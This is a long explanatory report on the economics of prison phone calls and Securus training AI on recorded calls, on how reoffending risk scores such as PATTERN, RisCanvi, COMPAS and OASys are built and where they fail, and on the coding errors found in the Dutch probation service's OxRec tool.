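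The FCC made other changes that raised prices. It stopped counting free minutes, so the same costs are now spread over fewer minutes. If a service costs $100 and people talk for 1,000 minutes, 200 of them free, the average cost rises from 10 to 12.5 cents a minute. The FCC also created a higher cap for jails holding fewer than 50 people and let companies add up to 2 cents a minute for the facility's own costs, but it kept the ban on site commissions.

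The table gives the maximum price per minute. The 2024 figures come from Prison Phone Justice and the others from the FCC's two 2025 orders. The 2021 caps covered phone calls between states or to other countries, and prisons and the largest jails could add a charge for their own costs.

| Type of call | 2021 caps | 2024 order | October 2025 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, from prison | 12¢ | 6¢ | 11¢ |
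| Phone, from jail | 14¢ to 21¢ | Up to 12¢ | 10¢ to 19¢ |
| Video, from prison | No cap | 16¢ | 25¢ |
| Video, from jail | No cap | 11¢ to 25¢ | 19¢ to 44¢ |

A 15-minute phone call from a prison can now cost $1.65, compared with 90 cents under the 2024 order. That is still slightly less than the 2021 rules allowed for a call to another state. Because the FCC changed several parts of the calculation at once, nobody can say how much of the 75-cent increase pays for surveillance, let alone for AI.

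In the hypothetical jail, the new cap is 13 cents a minute. Families would pay up to $284,700 a year, and the jail could recover at most $43,800 of its own costs. The sheriff has much less reason to choose an expensive company, but companies can still compete by offering more software now that they can't offer cash.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

Companies have had to comply with the October 2025 caps since 6 April 2026 (FCC, 2026). In July a Georgia sheriff backed a request by one of the largest phone companies to charge more than the caps allow, according to Law360's *Ga. Sheriff Says Call Rate Cap Waiver Needed For Rural Jails*.

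In early October 2026, the First Circuit federal appeals court upheld most of the 2024 order, including the FCC's power to ban site commissions. UCC Media Justice, a church group that took part in the case, welcomed the ruling as proof that the lower caps had been lawful. The ruling did not bring those caps back, because the FCC had already replaced them. In February, Securus and Pay Tel had moved to drop their own challenge to the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Securus, Pay Tel Looking to Drop Legal Challenge to Prison Phone Rates*.

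The dispute about surveillance costs continues in a separate case. The FCC's *Notice of Multicircuit Petitions for Review* (2025) lists five petitions against the October 2025 order, four from advocacy groups and one from NCIC, a phone company. One advocacy group, Direct Action for Rights and Equality, argues that the order makes callers pay for security measures that are not used and useful in providing calls. The First Circuit will hear the challenges together, and UCC Media Justice expects oral argument in 2027. Until the court rules, companies can keep charging up to the higher caps.

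### Consent to recording and consent to training

Callers hear a warning about recording, but according to Prison Phone Justice, people in custody probably don't know that a company could use the recordings to train an AI model. Wilkins writes in *Prisoners Alarmed to Discover That a Startup Is Training an AI* that Securus reportedly drew its training material from local jails, prisons and immigration detention centres.

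Hanging up can't stop a company from training AI on calls it has already recorded. Some of the Texas calls in Securus's training data must have ended before the company began the project in 2023, so nobody on them could have refused to let their calls be used this way.

Bianca Tylek, who runs Worth Rises, calls the arrangement "coercive consent" because people in custody have no other way to talk to their families. She also objects that Securus pays callers nothing for their data and is "actually charging them while collecting" it. Securus's president, Kevin Elder, defends the model as a way to catch crimes earlier. That argument, if correct, justifies using the model but doesn't address Tylek's complaint about how the company got the data to train it. A mother might accept that a jail listens for smuggling plots and still object to a private company building a product from her conversations.

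Securus was using prisoners' voices to develop technology before it had language models. John Dukes, who was held at Sing Sing prison in New York, said in a 2019 interview that the company had tested voice recognition on him. "Here's another part of myself that I had to give away", he said.

American law deals more clearly with making a recording than with reusing it. The federal Wiretap Act allows recording when one party to a call consents, and courts have generally found that a person consents by staying on the line after hearing a warning that the call is being recorded. They have not clearly settled whether that consent covers using the recording to train a commercial model. The act sets no deadline for deleting lawful recordings and gives callers no right to demand deletion, and the United States has no general federal privacy law. Illinois requires private companies to get written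 consent before they take a voiceprint, but it exempts contractors working for state agencies and local governments.

That leaves most decisions about retention to the custodian and the vendor, who can write them into a contract that families never see. Deleting a recording may not undo its use, because the deletion doesn't change a model already trained on it.

### Who keeps the data, and who loses it

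People in custody can lose their records while companies keep theirs. In *Incarcerated People Lose Treasured Media When Prisons Change Tablet Contracts* (2026), Quandt describes a Tennessee prisoner, Michelle Shoemaker, who had bought a tablet from JPay and spent more than $1,000 on songs and games for it. In March 2025 the state switched to a rival company, ViaPath, and confiscated the tablet. Shoemaker lost hundreds of emails and photographs, including the last words her mother wrote to her. In March 2026 she and another prisoner sued the state's prison commissioner for compensation.

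In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator, announced a settlement with ViaPath, then legally named Global Tel*Link, over a data breach. According to the FTC's complaint, in August 2020 the company and a contractor copied unencrypted personal data on nearly 650,000 users into an online test system and left it exposed to the internet. The data included Social Security numbers and payment details. A security researcher discovered the exposure, but the company waited about nine months to notify anyone affected, and then told only about 45,000 people. The FTC also alleged that the company kept telling prospective customers it had never had a breach.

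The company settled these allegations, so they were never proven at trial. The settlement required it to improve its security and notify the people it had left out. A jail that believed the company's assurances would have had no reason to score its bid lower, and the affected families could not have switched to another provider.

### What the money rewards

A larger archive gives a vendor more training material, and callers have already paid for the calls in it. Storage is cheap, so the vendor has little reason to delete recordings. Flags also help with sales, because the vendor can advertise the investigations that began with a flag, and few people will hear about the flags that led nowhere.

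The FCC's method adds another incentive. The agency plans to collect new data before it sets permanent caps, and higher reported security costs would raise the industry average used to set them. The two largest companies can move that average, while small companies barely can. The FCC removed the two companies' figures from the public version of its order, but contrasted them with those of the other companies, which together attributed only about 3.3% of their expenses to security.

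No one pays a vendor to measure false positives, though the work would be manageable. Staff could listen to a random sample of 400 flagged calls, each 15 minutes long, in about 100 hours and learn whether roughly 1% or 50% of the flags were right. But a vendor that published a figure near 1% would help its competitors win customers, and a sheriff who never asks for the figure can keep believing that the software works.

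Securus and Pay Tel told the FCC that jails without money from calls would give up tools that keep staff, prisoners and the public safe, and that voice identification protects people in custody from account theft. The National Sheriffs' Association adds that people make threats and commit crimes on these calls. The companies have a point about account theft, which harms other prisoners. But the Prison Policy Initiative says neither the companies nor the FCC has published data to support the industry's claims about costs. Even if jails need security tools, that doesn't show that the tools' flags are accurate.

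The risk of a sheriff switching companies would push vendors to avoid useless alerts only if jails recorded the outcome of each flag. In its next data collection, the FCC could ask every company that charges callers for monitoring what share of a random sample of its flags proved correct.

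## How reoffending risk scores are built and where prediction fails

A risk score estimates how likely a person in custody is to reoffend after release. Most of the scores that prisons use are simple sums, in which software adds points for youth, past convictions and misconduct in custody, and subtracts points for completed courses. The arithmetic is easy to follow, but deciding how many points each item deserves and what the total means requires thousands of old cases and several choices that statistics cannot settle.

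### Building a score

Developers start by choosing an outcome they can find in official records. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) gives the outcome for PATTERN, the score used in American federal prisons, as any new arrest or return to federal custody within three years of release, excluding traffic offences other than drunk driving. RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009, has a narrower outcome. It counts only people who receive a new prison sentence and return to prison to serve it within five years (Singh and Castillo, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, 2026).

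The developers then gather past cases. PATTERN's developers used records of 222,970 people who left federal prison between 2009 and 2015, according to *Tailoring to a mandate* (2022). RisCanvi's current training data covers only about 1,000 releases, because staff have to label each one by hand and the legal rules are complicated. For example, a man may return to prison for a crime he committed before his first sentence because the courts were slow to try him, which does not count as reoffending.

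Next comes the fitting of weights. In logistic regression, the method behind RisCanvi, a computer multiplies each of a person's characteristics (*x*) by a weight (*b*) and adds up the results:

*z* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ

It then converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ)

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a sum of −1 gives 27%. The computer looks for the weights that make the outcomes in the old records most probable.

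PATTERN's weights are whole numbers of points. On the men's scale for general reoffending, a man under 26 gets 35 points for his age and a man over 60 gets none. A long criminal record can add as many as 40 points, a violent offence adds 5, and a high school diploma takes off 2.

An invented prisoner aged 29 gets 28 points for his age, 16 for a middling criminal record and 1 for breaking a prison rule more than a year ago. He has no diploma, has never been violent, and has not had the drug treatment that staff think he needs. These leave his total at 45. The National Institute of Justice fitted a logistic regression to men's first scores, and the rounded results imply that a man with 45 points has about a 54% chance of a new arrest or return to custody within three years.

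Finally, officials divide the scale into risk levels. For men, a general score of 5 or less is minimum risk, 6 to 39 is low, 40 to 54 is medium, and anything higher is high. The invented prisoner is therefore medium risk. When he turns 30, his score drops 7 points to 38 because of his age alone, which makes him low risk. He could also reach low risk by completing two courses, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *First Step Act Assessments, Programming, and Incentives* (2026) states that only designated courses lower the score.

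No formula determines the cut-offs between risk levels. In April 2022, the attorney general moved PATTERN's general cut-offs, which changed some people's risk level even though nothing about them had changed.

### Checking it on new people

A model can fit old records well by picking up coincidences in them, so developers test it on people whose records they did not use to build it. They usually check how well the score ranks people by risk and whether its probabilities match how often people reoffend.

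The standard measure of how well a risk score ranks people is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends scored higher than a randomly chosen person who does not. Suppose two people who reoffend scored 60 and 30, and two who do not scored 40 and 10. There are four ways to pair a person who reoffends with one who does not, and the person who reoffends has the higher score in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. Scores assigned at random would have an average AUC of 0.5.

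PATTERN's AUC for general reoffending over three years was 0.775 for men and 0.776 for women in the National Institute of Justice's review, which followed 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019. The review calls this strong, but the score still misranks nearly a quarter of pairs in which one person reoffended and the other did not. Many of the pairs it ranks correctly are easy ones, such as a 22-year-old with a long record and a 65-year-old with none. An official comparing two similar prisoners will probably get less help than the AUC suggests.

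A risk score is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often people reoffend. For example, of the people given a 20% risk, about 20% should reoffend. A score can rank people well and still be badly calibrated. If a programmer accidentally halved every probability, the order of the prisoners and the AUC would stay the same, but a parole board would be told that each prisoner was half as likely to reoffend.

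### Arrests as a stand-in for crime

The outcome PATTERN predicts includes arrests of innocent people and leaves out crimes that police never solved. Someone returned to federal custody for a technical violation can count as a reoffender, just as someone who commits armed robbery can.

Heavier policing gives people longer criminal records, which raise their risk scores, and makes them more likely to be arrested again after release. Ordinary validation can't reveal this effect because reviewers check the scores against those later arrests, so a score could reach a perfect AUC of 1 by predicting whom the police will arrest rather than who will reoffend.

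Measuring reoffending by convictions instead of arrests would exclude people whom the courts cleared, but heavy policing would still raise the count because convictions start with arrests. The Bureau of Prisons announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley in 2023 to produce a conviction-based measure. The National Institute of Justice said in its review that nobody knew when the data would be ready.

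The choice of outcome also makes scores hard to compare between countries. FAIR-PReSONS's *System User Manual* (2026), written for a European tool, defines reoffending as going back to prison but applies the definition differently in each country. Greece counts people who return for a new offence, typically within three years. Bulgaria lacks the data for this definition, so its version uses a substitute that separates prison admissions from probation admissions, and a 30% risk there would not mean the same thing as a 30% risk in Greece.

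### Outcomes that nobody sees

Developers can only learn whether someone reoffends if that person is released. Suppose a parole board considers 100 young men with long records and releases 20 of them, choosing those with a job and a home waiting. Five of the 20 reoffend. If the developer's data include age and criminal record but not jobs or housing, the model will give all 100 a risk of about 25%. The developer cannot tell from the records whether that figure is right for the 80 who stayed in prison. They may have been more likely to reoffend, which would make the score too low for men like them, or the board may have misjudged them and they would have done as well as the men it released.

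Researchers can partly solve this problem where cases are assigned to decision-makers more or less at random. If one judge releases many more people than another, researchers can use the outcomes of the extra people she releases to estimate what would have happened to some of the people the stricter judge detained.

This problem affects PATTERN less than it affects pretrial scores, because most federal prisoners are released when their sentences end. But the review excluded anyone with an active detainer, which is a request from another authority to take custody of the person. The review's accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence of how well PATTERN predicts reoffending among people who go straight from federal prison to immigration detention.

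Waiting for outcomes causes a different gap in the training data, because RisCanvi's definition of reoffending takes five years to observe. When Singh and Castillo built new models to test on people released in 2019, they could confirm that some people released between 2015 and 2018 had gone back to prison, but not that the rest would stay out. Their training data included the 1,958 who had gone back but not the others. As a result, about 55% of the training cases involved a return to prison, compared with 29% of the test cases. When they left those years out entirely, the models were less accurate.

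### Weights that grow old or cross a border

Of the people who left Catalan prisons between 2010 and 2014, 44% went back within five years, compared with 29% of those who left in 2019. A score calibrated on the earlier group would predict about 50% more returns than actually happened in the later group. The pandemic may explain some of the fall, because it disrupted both crime and the courts, but prisoners' scores would be inflated whatever the cause.

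If everyone's risk has fallen by a similar amount, developers can repair the score by lowering *b*₀, the constant in the sum. The other weights often go out of date too. If police stop arresting people for possessing cannabis, an old drug conviction will predict fewer new arrests than it used to.

The same thing can happen when a custodian adopts a score developed in another country, as the Dutch probation service did with OxRec, because the score's weights reflect that country's policing and sentencing. A custodian can check the score against local records before using it on anyone, and has to repeat the check as those records change.

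### Equally accurate models that disagree

Developers normally pick one model and discard others that performed about as well. Two models might have the same error rate but misclassify different people, so a prisoner's risk level could depend on which one the developers happened to keep.

Singh and Castillo tested how often this happens, using records of 17,542 releases from Catalan prisons. They identified reoffending with software that applied the legal definition, and checked the software against labels made by the justice department's researchers. They searched for simple points-based models that were nearly as accurate as the best they could find and made similar errors across groups defined by age, sex and nationality. They also required that no sign of progress in prison raise a score. They found 78 such models, with quite different weights.

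One way to measure disagreement among models is to calculate the chance that two picked at random agree about a given person. If *r* of *K* models flag someone as a likely reoffender, then *r*(*K* − *r*) of the *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs disagree. With 78 models, and so 3,003 pairs, 97% of pairs agree about a man whom 77 models flag, but only 49% agree about a man whom 39 flag.

Agreement averaged 91% across everyone released in 2019, and all 78 models agreed about nearly 70% of people. Models with similar accuracy can agree much less often. If each model were wrong about 35% of people, agreement could be as low as 54%. In Catalonia, the models mostly disagreed about people close to the cut-off.

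For those people, Singh and Castillo propose using whichever model gives the lowest score, so a person counts as a likely reoffender only if all 78 models agree. Castillo (2026) summarises this as "In case of doubt, prefer the lower risk". The proposal draws on *favor rei*, the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused.

The table gives results for 1,881 people released in 2019. An outside audit had recommended replacing RisCanvi with CatBoost, a more complex kind of model.

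| Model | Wrongly flagged, among people who stayed out | Missed, among people who went back | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi, now in use | 5.2% | 84.3% | 71.5% |
| CatBoost | 46.6% | 12.1% | 63.6% |
| One points-based model | 43.0% | 17.0% | 64.6% |
| Lowest score from 78 models | 27.8% | 31.1% | 71.2% |

The proposed rule wrongly flags far fewer people than a single new model does. But among people released in 2019, it wrongly flags about 370, compared with about 70 for RisCanvi. A Catalan prisoner who would not reoffend is better off with RisCanvi, even though it is a poor tool. RisCanvi's overall accuracy means little, because a tool that flagged nobody would have been right for 71% of people.

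The lowest-score rule also does little to improve prediction. Averaging the share of each group classified correctly gives 70.6% for the rule and 70.0% for the single points-based model, so the rule mainly produces fewer false alarms but more misses. A stricter cut-off on one model would do the same. The rule's advantage is that nobody gets a high rating merely because developers kept one model instead of another.

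### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about risk scores began with *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), ProPublica's investigation of a commercial score called COMPAS. Its reporters obtained the scores of over 7,000 people whom police in Broward County, Florida, had arrested during 2013 and 2014, and looked up which of them faced new charges within two years.

The risk-scoring tool COMPAS rated Brisha Borden high risk and Vernon Prater low risk. Borden, a Black 18-year-old, had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend and dropped them when a woman ran after them. Prater, a white 41-year-old, had shoplifted tools and had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for stealing electronics from a warehouse.

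Of the people that the risk score COMPAS rated likely to reoffend, 61% had a new arrest within two years. Of those it rated likely to commit a violent crime, only 20% went on to do so. The overall error rate was similar for Black and white defendants, but the kinds of error differed. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had given a higher-risk rating to 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, it had rated white defendants low risk more often than Black defendants.

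Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, disputed ProPublica's analysis. It argued that a rating should mean the same thing whoever receives it, and that COMPAS met this standard. ProPublica's data broadly supported the company on this point, since 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with a higher-risk rating reoffended.

Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, showed in a 2017 paper why both sides could be right about the numbers. Her argument uses four quantities:

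- *p* is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people who reoffend whom the score did not flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the score flagged.

They are tied together by arithmetic:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

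Suppose a score has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people reoffend, and the score flags 300 of them. Those 300 make up 60% of everyone flagged, so the score also flags 200 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The score flags 180 of them, along with 120 of the 700 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of about 17%.

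Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the score misses the same share of people who reoffend in each. But the score is more than twice as likely to flag someone who would not reoffend if that person is in the first group. No designer can remove that difference while keeping the other two quantities equal, unless both groups reoffend at the same rate or the score never flags anyone wrongly.

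Choosing between the standards means deciding whose interests matter more. A parole board wants "high risk" to mean the same thing for every applicant, while a Black prisoner who would not reoffend wants the same chance of a correct rating as a white prisoner who would not. The proof also takes the base rates as given, but they come from arrest records and so partly reflect policing.

### PATTERN's accuracy and what it controls

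The First Step Act, a 2018 law, requires the Bureau of Prisons to score federal prisoners' risk of reoffending. *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, explains how the score affects the time they serve. Eligible prisoners can earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of successfully participating in programmes. They earn 5 more if they are rated minimum or low risk and their level has not risen over two assessments. Over 360 days, they would earn 180 days of credit instead of 120. The credits count towards early supervised release or a move to home confinement or a halfway house, but prisoners rated medium or high risk must persuade the warden to apply them.

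PATTERN has a second scale for violent reoffending, and a prisoner must be low or minimum risk on both scales to get the extra days. The hypothetical 29-year-old scores 23 on the violent scale, which is low, so after his birthday he can qualify for the faster rate and no longer needs to petition the warden.

The table gives the review's results for general reoffending over three years, using each person's last score before release. "Wrongly flagged" people were in the medium or high group but did not reoffend, and "missed" people were in the minimum or low group but did. The table omits Asian women because the sample included only 96.

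| Group | Reoffended | AUC | Wrongly flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 47% | 0.775 | 29% | 30% |
| White men | 43% | 0.799 | 19% | 37% |
| Black men | 50% | 0.753 | 41% | 23% |
| Hispanic men | 42% | 0.768 | 23% | 39% |
| Native American men | 72% | 0.734 | 41% | 25% |
| Asian men | 28% | 0.860 | 12% | 37% |
| All women | 31% | 0.776 | 11% | 64% |
| White women | 34% | 0.775 | 11% | 64% |
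| Black women | 27% | 0.783 | 13% | 57% |
| Hispanic women | 28% | 0.759 | 9% | 69% |
| Native American women | 55% | 0.732 | 11% | 64% |

PATTERN's AUCs for men and women are almost identical, so they don't show how much its errors differ between the two groups. It wrongly flags far fewer women than men, and it misses nearly two-thirds of the women who reoffend.

Among men who did not reoffend, PATTERN rated 41% of Black men and 19% of white men as medium or high risk. Black men's higher base rate of reoffending explains only part of this gap. Under Chouldechova's formula, if PATTERN's PPV and miss rate for Black men had matched those for white men, the higher base rate would have produced a false positive rate of about 25% for Black men.

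PATTERN also falls short of the standard that Northpointe defended. By the review's counts, 63% of white men rated medium risk reoffended, compared with 55% of Black men and 78% of Native American men. At the same score, Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men, and Black women 7.9 points less likely than white women. Both gaps had grown since the previous review. On the violent scale, however, Black men were about 5 points more likely than white men with the same score to have a new arrest for violence. The National Institute of Justice calls these differences its leading concern about PATTERN and says there is no simple solution.

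Because arrests may overstate reoffending by Black people, the general scale's true overestimate of their risk could be larger than the review found.

The score is less accurate at the first assessment, when it starts to affect someone. The AUC for men's general reoffending was 0.739 at that point. Some of the later gain in accuracy reflects changes in the prisoners, whose general scores fell by 7.5 points on average, with ageing accounting for about a third of the fall. Among men whose risk level fell, 36% reoffended, compared with 47% of those whose level stayed the same. This is evidence that changes in the score help predict reoffending, but it does not prove that the courses caused the men's improvement.

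Everyone in the review left prison before PATTERN came into use in January 2020, and researchers calculated their scores from old files. The review therefore could not detect the errors that daily use adds. GAO found that the bureau completed the first assessment on time for only about 75% of the 57,902 people who arrived between June 2022 and March 2024. The bureau also scores people on a waiting list for high school equivalency classes as if they were taking part, which the tested version does not do. An earlier official review had found mistakes in PATTERN's scoring and code, so the department rebuilt the tool as version 1.3, which was still the latest version in 2026, according to GAO.

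### OASys in England and Wales

The prison and probation services of England and Wales have used the Offender Assessment System, OASys, since 2001. *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system*, which the civil liberties group Statewatch based partly on its freedom of information requests, reports 9,420 assessments in one week of January 2025. The results inform decisions about bail, sentencing, the type of prison a person goes to and access to courses.

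OASys calculates several risk scores. One uses facts such as sex, age, offence type and number of previous sanctions to estimate the percentage chance of proven reoffending within one and two years. Two others, for general and violent reoffending, combine that percentage with a prison or probation officer's answers about housing, drug use, temper and attitudes, so a clerk who enters too many past convictions inflates all three scores.

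An official evaluation quoted by Statewatch found that OASys ranked reoffending risk more accurately for white people than for Black, Asian and mixed-ethnicity people, for women than for men, and for older people than for younger ones. After the evaluators allowed for differences in risk between groups, their greatest concern was the lower accuracy for ethnic minorities. Proven reoffending was also significantly below the predicted rate overall, so the tool overstated the average person's risk.

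Those results depend on the answers officers enter. Prisoners told Statewatch that their files listed the wrong offences, attributed a co-defendant's details to them or described them as gang members without evidence. One former prisoner said others had warned him that speaking openly about his problems could damage his chances of parole. If prisoners are penalised for speaking openly, the tool will be based on worse information. Statewatch's interviews cannot show how common these errors are, and the official evaluation was not designed to find them. The Ministry of Justice has been piloting a replacement since December 2024 and planned to introduce it nationally in 2026.

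### Scores compared with human judgement

Without a score, officials would still have to decide whom to release, and their predictions have faults too. Singh and Castillo cite a 2025 study, which Castillo co-wrote, showing that both laypeople and experts tend to overestimate the risk of reoffending. The study found that assessments were most accurate when trained professionals followed a structured method and could overrule the model.

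In a 2018 study, people recruited online predicted reoffending about as accurately as the COMPAS risk score. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College gave them short descriptions of Broward County defendants, including age, sex and criminal record. Individually, participants were right about 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Pooling their answers raised their accuracy to 67%. But they learned after each answer whether they had been right, which parole boards almost never do.

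The strongest case for using scores to reduce detention comes from a 2018 study of bail decisions in New York City. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges with a model trained on the same kinds of cases, and used differences in judges' leniency to estimate what detained people would have done if released. They calculated that following the model could cut the number of people in jail by up to 42% without increasing crime. This was a simulation, and real judges might have overruled the model or applied it unevenly.

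A PATTERN score can support a prisoner's release. At their last assessment, 47.5% of men and 80.3% of women in the National Institute of Justice's sample were rated minimum or low risk on both scales. Under today's rules, those ratings would let eligible prisoners earn credits at the faster rate. Among men rated minimum risk for general reoffending, fewer than 10% reoffended, compared with 78% of those rated high. An official who relied on the offence alone would find it hard to tell those two groups apart, and a prisoner rated minimum risk can use the rating as evidence against an official's hunch.

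Human judgement can also correct a score in a prisoner's favour, but this only helps if other officials respect the correction. In Catalonia, prison teams have sometimes lowered a high RisCanvi rating and recorded their reasons. Singh and Castillo cite reports that prosecutors then quoted the original rating to oppose parole.

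## The faulty reoffending score at the Dutch probation service

From 2018 to February 2026, the Dutch probation service used a tool called OxRec to estimate how likely suspects and convicted people were to reoffend. Its software contained three errors from the start, and nobody found them until inspectors examined the code in 2025. The Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms", 2026) describes the errors in enough detail to follow how each one changed people's scores.

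The service consists of three organisations, including one that specialises in addiction and one that belongs to the Salvation Army. They advise prosecutors, judges and prison authorities on a person's circumstances and risk of reoffending, and suggest conditions such as treatment or a ban on visiting certain places. This advice influences whether a suspect goes into pre-trial detention and what sentence a court imposes, according to the Dutch justice ministry's internal briefing *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026).

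Probation officers used OxRec more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. The result appeared in the report that went to the judge, and the inspectors found 97 published court judgments that mention it. Dutch courts publish only some of their judgments, so the total is probably higher.

### How OxRec produces a score

Researchers at Oxford University developed OxRec in 2016 from the records of 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons at some point between 2001 and 2009. They fitted the weights with Cox regression, a statistical method that also takes account of how soon people reoffend. The probation service argued that OxRec is not AI because it does not keep learning once in use, but most machine-learning systems don't either, as Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) point out in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*

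A Dutch probation officer answers 13 multiple-choice questions, on matters such as age, length of detention, past violence, work, income, neighbourhood and drug use. Each answer has a weight. For violent reoffending, for example, being a woman takes 1.364 off the total and misusing drugs adds 0.4117. In a Cox model, the total (*z*) becomes a probability (*p*) like this:

*p* = 1 − *S*ʳ, where *r* = *e*ᶻ

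*S* is the share of people with a total of zero who do not reoffend during the period, and *r* is this person's expected rate of reoffending divided by theirs.

OxRec estimates the chance that a person will commit any new offence, or a violent one, within one year and within two years. For any new offence, a two-year chance below 30% counts as low risk and 50% or more as high. The limits for a violent offence are 10% and 30%.

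Before adopting OxRec, the service asked the tool's developers to test it on the records of 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. OxRec predicted far more reoffending than had taken place, so the developers multiplied every prediction by a constant to make the average match the actual rate. They did not retrain the model, so the Swedish weights still determined how people ranked by risk.

### Three errors in the code

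OxRec has one formula for people in detention and another for everyone else. The probation service's software swapped them, which gave people in detention lower risk scores than the correct formula would have and gave everyone else higher ones. In a simplified example, the correct formulas give a prisoner a 34% chance of reoffending and a similar man living at home 27%. Swapping the formulas makes the prisoner low risk and the man at home medium risk.

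The software also treated anyone who had spent less than six months in detention as if they had not been detained. Because the formulas were swapped, these people got the formula for people in detention, which was the right one for them, so the two errors cancelled out. Correcting only the swap would therefore give short-term prisoners the wrong formula.

The remaining error was in the weight for drug problems, which was 0.512 for general reoffending instead of 0.571. Suppose a man's other answers give him a 33% chance of reoffending within two years. Leaving aside the Dutch adjustment, the correct weight for a drug problem multiplies his *r* by 1.77. His chance becomes 1 − 0.67^1.77, or 51%, which is high risk. The wrong weight multiplies *r* by 1.67 and gives him 49%, which is medium risk, so the error can change the label that a judge reads.

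Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, told NL Times that the errors arose in the service's local software and that the original developers had no part in it (*Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending*, 2026).

### Faults in the method

Even with perfect code, the Dutch version would have differed from the Oxford researchers' tool. The original also used migration background and severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The service dropped migration background because the Dutch constitution bans discrimination, and the developers left out severe mental illness because they had no Dutch data on it. The weights in a model depend on each other. If people with psychosis often misuse drugs, for instance, removing psychosis should change the weight for drugs. Developers usually fit all the weights again after removing a factor, but nobody did so here.

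The software scored everyone as if they had no severe mental illness, and officers could not correct this. People who did have one got scores that were too low. That can spare someone strict conditions, but it can also mean that nobody recommends treatment.

The software gave every person 30.75% of the original weight for migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had such a background. A person either has a migration background or does not, so this step alone made every Dutch score differ at least slightly from the original tool's. The inspectorate's finding that OxRec never gave a correct prediction is therefore true, but it sounds worse than it is because even a slight difference made a prediction incorrect.

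The service also changed the definitions of 11 of the 13 remaining characteristics. In the Swedish data, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month, while Dutch officers also counted volunteering and looking after children. OxRec's AUC, which measures how well it ranks people by risk, fell from 0.75 in Sweden to 0.68 in the Dutch test. The developers thought the new definitions might have contributed to the drop. The Dutch test did not use the service's faulty software, so the scores that reached Dutch courts may have ranked people less well than those in the test.

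Fazel disputes the inspectorate's criticism that OxRec relies on old Swedish data, because the developers revised it for the Netherlands and published the results. They did match the overall level of risk to Dutch records, but the weights given to each risk factor still come from the Swedish data, as the inspectorate says.

### How many scores were wrong

The inspectorate estimated the combined effect of the coding errors and the missing characteristics by generating every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million. It calculated the score for each one twice, once with the developers' published formulas and Dutch calibration, and once the way the service's software did. Errors in the table are in percentage points, so a score of 34% that should have been 39% is 5 points too low.

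| Result, as a share of combinations | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct risk category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Percentage score too low | 75% | 58% |
| Average error when too low | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average error when too high | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

All 97 court judgments that the inspectors found cited the general score, which was the worse affected of the two.

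These figures give equal weight to every possible combination of answers, but some combinations are far more common among real people than others. Half of the combinations include severe mental illness, while Fazel told NL Times that no more than 3% of people in comparable groups have one. Long detention is also overrepresented, because three of OxRec's four detention lengths are six months or more. The service's caseload includes many suspects and convicted people who are not in detention, and the swap made their scores too high. The true share of overestimates could therefore be well above the simulation's.

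In its press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), the inspectorate missed this distinction and said the errors had led to a wrong risk assessment in about a quarter of cases. The full report gives 21% and does not present this as a count of cases.

Fazel says the inspectorate exaggerated the problem. Using simulated data for 100,000 people, he and his colleagues put the average difference in predicted risk at about 1%. The inspectorate's figures for violent reoffending imply an average error of about 0.9 points, so the two estimates would roughly match if he meant that score. For general reoffending, the inspectorate's figures give an average error of about 5 points, or about 2 if overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Fazel did not tell NL Times which score he meant or whether he had let errors cancel. A small average error also doesn't show how many people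 were put in the wrong category, as the case of the man with the drug problem illustrates.

Both simulations compare the faulty software's results with those of OxRec as its developers intended it, not with actual reoffending. The inspectorate also did not study how the errors affected the service's advice or anyone's sentence.

### Why nobody noticed for seven years

OxRec's formulas and weights were public, so a programmer could have worked out a few scores by hand from the developers' paper and compared them with those on the screen. This would probably have exposed the swap within a day. The inspectorate concluded that the service had too few software tests to catch it. The developers had compared the tool's predictions with real outcomes before the launch, but the service never repeated that check. No single person or committee was responsible for the tool, and the people who understood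 it worked in different parts of the three organisations.

Probation officers had little chance of spotting the errors. They saw a percentage and a category but not the weights behind them, and a score of 34% looks as plausible as one of 39%. They also often don't find out whether the people they assess reoffend.

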